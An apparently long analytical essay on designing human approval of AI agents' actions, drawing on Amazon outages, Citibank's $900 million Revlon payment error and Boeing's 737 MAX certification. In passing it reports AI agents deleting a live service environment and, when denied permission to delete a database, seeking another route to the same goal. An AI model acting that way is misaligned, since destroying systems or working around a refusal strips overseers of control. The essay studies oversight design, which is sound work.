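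However, people are held responsible only after the damage is done. The prospect may make them more careful when they set up an agent, but the engineer who caused the failure on 2 March could not have restored 120,000 lost orders. IBM has warned that keeping humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", in which a nominal human check shifts the blame. Amazon's approach carries a similar risk if managers press engineers to use agents, somebody else gives those engineers an overly broad role, and only the engineers are held responsible for the result. Whoever granted the role should share the responsibility.

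In addition to assigning responsibility, Amazon has fixed rules that prohibit destructive actions, a maximum level of access for each agent, and narrower permissions that software generates for each task. Whoever writes the fixed rules decides in advance about thousands of actions, so a mistake in them can do more harm than one careless approval. Security, operations and engineering could review those rules together without meeting over every request.

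Brandwine also said that an agent upgrading a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it, even without any malicious instruction. If the software tells the agent only that it lacks permission to delete the database, the agent looks for another way to reach the same goal. Brandwine says that Amazon gets dramatically better results by explaining that the deletion would disrupt the live system and telling the agent to avoid such disruption. Approvers should therefore give a reason when they refuse an action, and they need some knowledge of the system to give a useful one.

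### Where insiders' speed and knowledge count

The argument against insider approvers is that they share the company's interest in shipping changes and defending its products. The counterargument is that nobody else has the knowledge or can act in time. An outsider would probably not have known that the wiki was out of date or which permissions the engineer's role was supposed to include.

The speed of approval can matter a great deal. If Amazon lost 6.3 million orders over about six hours on 5 March, that was an average of 17,500 a minute. At that rate, waiting an hour for an outsider to understand a repair would have lost about a million more orders. Security teams also argue for speed. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, says that cyber defence has moved from people approving actions to AI acting under human oversight, which makes sense when an attack is under way.

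Most of an agent's actions are not urgent repairs. Cost Explorer reports what customers have spent, and Amazon says none of them asked about the outage. An engineer could probably have waited until the next morning for someone to review the deletion of the service's environment. A company can therefore let insiders approve urgent repairs quickly and still require slower, more independent approval for deletions that can wait.

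Speed matters even less once an incident is over. An outside investigator can spend weeks learning how a system works, as long as the company hands over the records and doesn't control the investigator's fee or next contract. For the December outage, the useful records would be the engineer's role, Kiro's settings at the time and the log of any prompts. If they showed that the engineer had read a clear warning and approved the deletion, Amazon's description of the outage as user error would be much better supported. If they showed that Kiro had deleted the environment without asking, the investigator would need to find out who had allowed an agent to do that, and whether that person knew what the role allowed.

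## Case reports from payments and aircraft certification

Amazon's outages remain in dispute partly because outsiders can't read its logs. In two older cases, neither involving AI agents, a court and a congressional committee obtained the records and questioned the people involved. At Citibank, three people who shared the same mistaken belief approved a payment. At Boeing, the people who approved designs on the regulator's behalf depended on the company for their pay.

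### Three approvals of the same mistake

Citibank handled payments from the cosmetics company Revlon to its lenders on a $1.8 billion loan. On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan in full. District Judge Jesse Furman heard the resulting case without a jury, and his February 2021 opinion explains how three people allowed the transfer.

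Some lenders were moving their share of the loan into a new one. The easiest way to handle this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying all the lenders, and divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. Flexcube's instructions required staff to enter the wash account in three fields, called principal, front and fund, but they entered it only in the principal field.

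| Person | Employer | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Wipro, a contractor in India | Enter the payment in Flexcube |
| Checker | Wipro | Review the entry and ask for final approval |
| Approver | Citibank, in the United States | Give final approval |

Judge Furman found that all three believed the principal field was enough. When agreeing to the payment, the approver remarked that the principal was going to the wash account. So the approver had considered the right danger and was wrong only about how the software prevented it. Neither reading the entry more slowly nor training in automation bias would have helped.

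Before releasing the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but the warning didn't include the amount. Because the interest was meant to leave the bank, the same warning would have appeared if the staff had filled in all three fields, so it gave them no reason to stop.

The third check added nothing because the approver tested the entry against the same false rule as the other two. This was a common cause, as described in the theory section, and it sets a minimum error rate that extra approvers can't reduce. Hiding each person's answer from the next would not have helped, since all three would have given the same wrong answer separately. The approvals looked more independent than they were because the three people worked for two employers on two continents, and one was senior to the others.

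The team noticed the missing money the next morning, but at first reported a fault in the Flexcube software. They still trusted their understanding of its fields more than the software. Asking approvers whether they are sure will not expose a mistaken belief like that, but having the checker compare each entry with the written instructions might have exposed it with little extra work.

### Whether another function would have caught it

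A colleague from another function would probably have caught the mistake only with different knowledge or a different view of the payment. Someone who maintained Flexcube might have noticed the two unfilled fields. Revlon's account manager would have known that the company wasn't repaying its loan, but would have had no reason to object after reading that the principal was going to the wash account.

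If the screen had shown the total about to leave the bank, someone in the cash management team could have compared it with the interest due and found it more than 100 times too large, perhaps without knowing Flexcube. The original three could have done the same. The missing total therefore seems to have mattered more than the absence of someone from cash management, and it would have been easier to supply.

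Judge Furman recommended a similar check, in which banks would always send a separate notice a set time before a payment, so that a mismatch between the two would reveal an error (Faegre Drinker, *Banks Urged to Create Payment Notice Standards After $900M Transfer Error*, 2021). This would make the recipient a kind of second checker, though one with an interest in keeping the money. The lenders who kept the payments sent in error told the court they had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would make such a bad mistake, according to the Lincoln Daily News.

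An organisation can make the comparison itself. At the budgeting company, before the agent starts, the engineer launching it could list the fields the supplier needs, which are names and telephone numbers. Software could then compare this list with the fields the agent proposes to copy and show the approver that the agent would also copy birth dates. The check works only if someone other than the agent writes the list, and it would miss a field the engineer wrongly included.

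Recovering the money took far longer than approving the payment. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but fund managers acting for other lenders, who had received more than $500 million, refused. Judge Furman let them keep it under a New York doctrine called discharge for value, which can protect a creditor who receives money it is owed without knowing that the payment was a mistake.

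On 8 September 2022, just over two years after the payment, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit unanimously reversed the result in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022). Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the doctrine did not apply because the debt was not due for another three years. *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (Hill, 2022) reports that Leval called the lenders' gain a "huge windfall". The court sent the case back for further proceedings (Seward & Kissel, *Down to the Wire*, 2022). A company that sorts payments by how easily it can undo them should count a transfer like this as hard to undo, even if it would eventually recover the money through the courts.

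### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new US aircraft design, but for more than 50 years it has delegated much of the work to qualified people in industry, as US law allows. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this delegation changed before the MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

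Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, each of whom dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a company appoint and manage its own representatives. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 representatives, who assessed designs for the FAA. Boeing managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer.

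The FAA intended to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and keep work that was new or critical to safety. But according to the House committee, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's share of the MAX work shrank as the project went on. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The inspector general counted 42 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, about one for every 36 representatives.

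The delegated matters included MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it was central to both crashes.

### Knowledge that stayed inside the company

The House committee describes several occasions when Boeing's representatives knew something important about the MAX and did not tell the FAA.

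| When | What a representative knew or did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Approved describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | Boeing kept the name MCAS for internal use |
| 2015–2018 | Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic" | No rule required them to tell the FAA, and they did not |
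| 2016 | Questioned what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly | Boeing found no real breach of a requirement and made minor adjustments; the FAA did not hear of the concern |
| 2017 | Knew that a warning about disagreement between two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or customers |

The 2016 case is the most useful for anyone choosing approvers. The representative had enough expertise to see a problem that an outsider might never have thought to ask about, and was willing to raise it, but only colleagues at Boeing heard the concern, and they explained it away. At the budgeting company, a security analyst whose concerns go only to the head of product would be in much the same position, however well qualified.

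The FAA also relied on outdated information. In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power over the aircraft, but did not update the affected certification plans or notify the FAA's oversight office. A separate FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing about the redesign. If its approval had lapsed when the design changed, as the approval in the Texas slides does, Boeing would have had to request it again.

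An international review that the FAA commissioned in 2019 concluded that its technical staff would probably have spotted the danger of MCAS if they had known the details. It reached this conclusion after two crashes, when everyone knew which detail to look for. The House committee says only that fuller reporting might have prevented the accidents.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. It covers only Boeing, so it can't show whether delegation worked better at other manufacturers. Boeing disputes part of the 2013 account, saying its team had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replies that the same record includes a proposal to describe it differently to outsiders. A draft FAA review found that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with the agency's rules. If that finding is right, an approver who asked only whether Boeing had broken a rule could have honestly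 approved the design.

### How much pressure the representatives felt

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the people at the company who served as FAA representatives, and more than 520 responded. Of these, 39% said they had felt what they saw as undue pressure, and 80% of that group had felt it more than once. In answer to another question, 29% said they worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Respondents said the causes of the pressure included heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion from serving as both Boeing's experts and the FAA's representatives.

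People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, or they may have been too nervous to. If the unit had about 1,500 members at the time of the survey, and none of the nonrespondents had felt pressure, the share who had felt it would still be about 14%. The survey measured what people felt, so it can't show how many of them approved something they should have refused.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House committee that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting pressure. But people can understand the process and still be afraid to use it. Boeing's chief engineer said that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited the company's response and agreed with it.

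Moving the decisions to the FAA would not have removed the pressure. In a survey of FAA safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed responded, so the true share could be quite different. The committee also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, which shows that a company can influence an outside approver's decisions through the approver's manager.

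### The case for delegation

Boeing's engineers know Boeing's aircraft better than anyone at the FAA could, and the gap grows as aircraft become more complex. This is why aviation authorities around the world use manufacturers' employees to approve certification work. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited by the inspector general.

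The FAA could not have done this work itself with the staff it had. The international review found only 24 engineers in the office overseeing Boeing. Six were senior, and some of the others had little experience of judging whether aircraft were airworthy. Giving them every decision would have replaced approvers who had a conflict of interest with people who lacked the time or knowledge to do the job well. A larger staff might solve this, but the FAA would have to hire and train them, and keep them involved enough in the work to maintain their expertise.

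US commercial aviation also had a strong safety record. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over the 20 years before the first MAX crash. From 2010 to 2018, one passenger died on a US airline, while US airlines and others made more than 10 million flights in the country each year. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* quotes the FAA's defence that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs".

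This record is strong evidence that approval by insiders doesn't usually lead to unsafe aircraft. It is weaker evidence about the newer form of delegation, which was not fully in place until 2009, because many aircraft flying in the following decade had older designs. Pilots, maintenance crews and air traffic controllers also deserve some of the credit. Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so a count of deaths on US airlines leaves them out.

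The dispute is therefore mainly about who appoints and protects the insiders who approve designs, rather than whether insiders should approve them at all. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives in the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they failed to decide as the FAA would, and that the new one lacked this check. The engineer's expertise was the same under both. Similarly, the same audit firms in Gujarat reported differently once factories no longer chose and paid them.

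Unions representing FAA staff warned in 2017 that the agency was moving from direct review to audits months or years after approval. They thought these audits were unlikely to find unsafe features, and pointed out that passengers would be flying on the aircraft in the meantime. Auditing a sample of approved agent actions has the same weakness when the actions are irreversible, so an independent person has to review the most dangerous ones before they happen.

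### Keeping insiders and protecting them

The House committee wanted better training for representatives, a direct way for them to raise concerns with the FAA, and faster removal of anyone who put the company's interests first. Since 2016, a settlement with the FAA had already barred the two most senior people in Boeing's programme from advocating for the company.

Congress went further in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It gave the FAA a say in who could join the unit and made it unlawful for supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners to interfere with a representative's work. A legal ban helps more against a threat that leaves evidence than against a slightly smaller pay rise, which a manager can explain in many other ways.

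The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. It concluded that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising how it managed its representatives. But managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings, and the panel thought this affected how well representatives did their work.

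Employees also questioned whether Boeing's systems for reporting safety concerns would protect them. ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* links their hesitation to managers' conflicts of interest. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but had more work to do. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the findings, one senator said interference was still occurring and noted that the FAA had cut Boeing's time to produce a plan from six months to 90 days. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

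A company could protect its own approvers in similar ways, though nobody has tested these measures on people who approve agents' actions.

| Hold over the approver | At Boeing | Protection in an approval pool |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Boeing appointed its own representatives | Someone who launches no agents appoints and removes approvers |
| Pay and layoffs | The panel found that retaliation was still possible | A manager outside the requester's department reviews any pay or layoff decision about an approver |
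| Access to others | Managers and advisers stood between representatives and the FAA | Approvers can take a concern straight to the board or an outside auditor |
| Workload | Representatives named it as a cause of pressure | The company limits requests per approver and pauses the rest |

The budgeting company could also compare pay rises for approvers who often refuse requests with those for approvers who rarely do. But with only six approvers, a difference could easily be due to chance, and reviewing individual decisions would reveal more.

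In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. That September, it began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates that declare a newly built 737 MAX or 787 safe to fly, a task the agency had taken over in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and the FAA would issue the certificates in alternate weeks. Certifying individual aircraft in this way is a different task from approving designs.

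Alternating weeks is also a way to compare insiders with outsiders, because both judge aircraft from the same production lines. If FAA inspectors found many more faults in their weeks, Boeing's own approvals would look too lenient. A company could alternate its insider and outside approvers in the same way, as long as requesters couldn't save difficult requests for the more lenient week.

### Two failures out of an unknown number

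The Citibank and Boeing cases are well known because the failures did so much damage. They show that three approvers can share one false belief, and that insiders can know about a danger without the regulator hearing of it. We can't tell from them how often either happens, because nobody has counted the mistaken payments that Citibank's three-person rule stopped or the unsafe designs that Boeing's representatives sent back.

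Famous failures can even make the better rule look worse. Suppose 100 banks require three approvers and each makes one huge mistaken payment every ten years, while five banks require one approver and each makes one every year. Newspapers would report ten such payments a year at the banks with three approvers and five at the banks with one, although each bank with one approver would make them ten times as often.

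People approving an agent's actions also have less time than the people in either case. Boeing and the FAA spent years on fewer than 100 certification tasks, while the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically spent 16 to 39 seconds on each request. Citibank's team didn't discover its mistake until the next day, and an agent working overnight could have repeated it in dozens of payments, each with three approvals.

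A company whose agents make hundreds of requests a week can learn a lot about its approvers within months by planting test requests, whereas an aircraft manufacturer certifies new designs too rarely to learn much from its approvers' record. Some of the planted requests could exploit a common belief about the software, such as a belief about which fields keep money inside the company.

At Citibank a person entered the payment, and at Boeing engineers chose how to describe MCAS. An AI agent often both chooses the action and writes the description that the approver reads. If the agent is wrong about what a setting does, its description will probably repeat the error, as the checker's request did at Citibank. Separate software should therefore work out the amount, destination and affected fields from the action itself and show them to the approver next to the agent's description.
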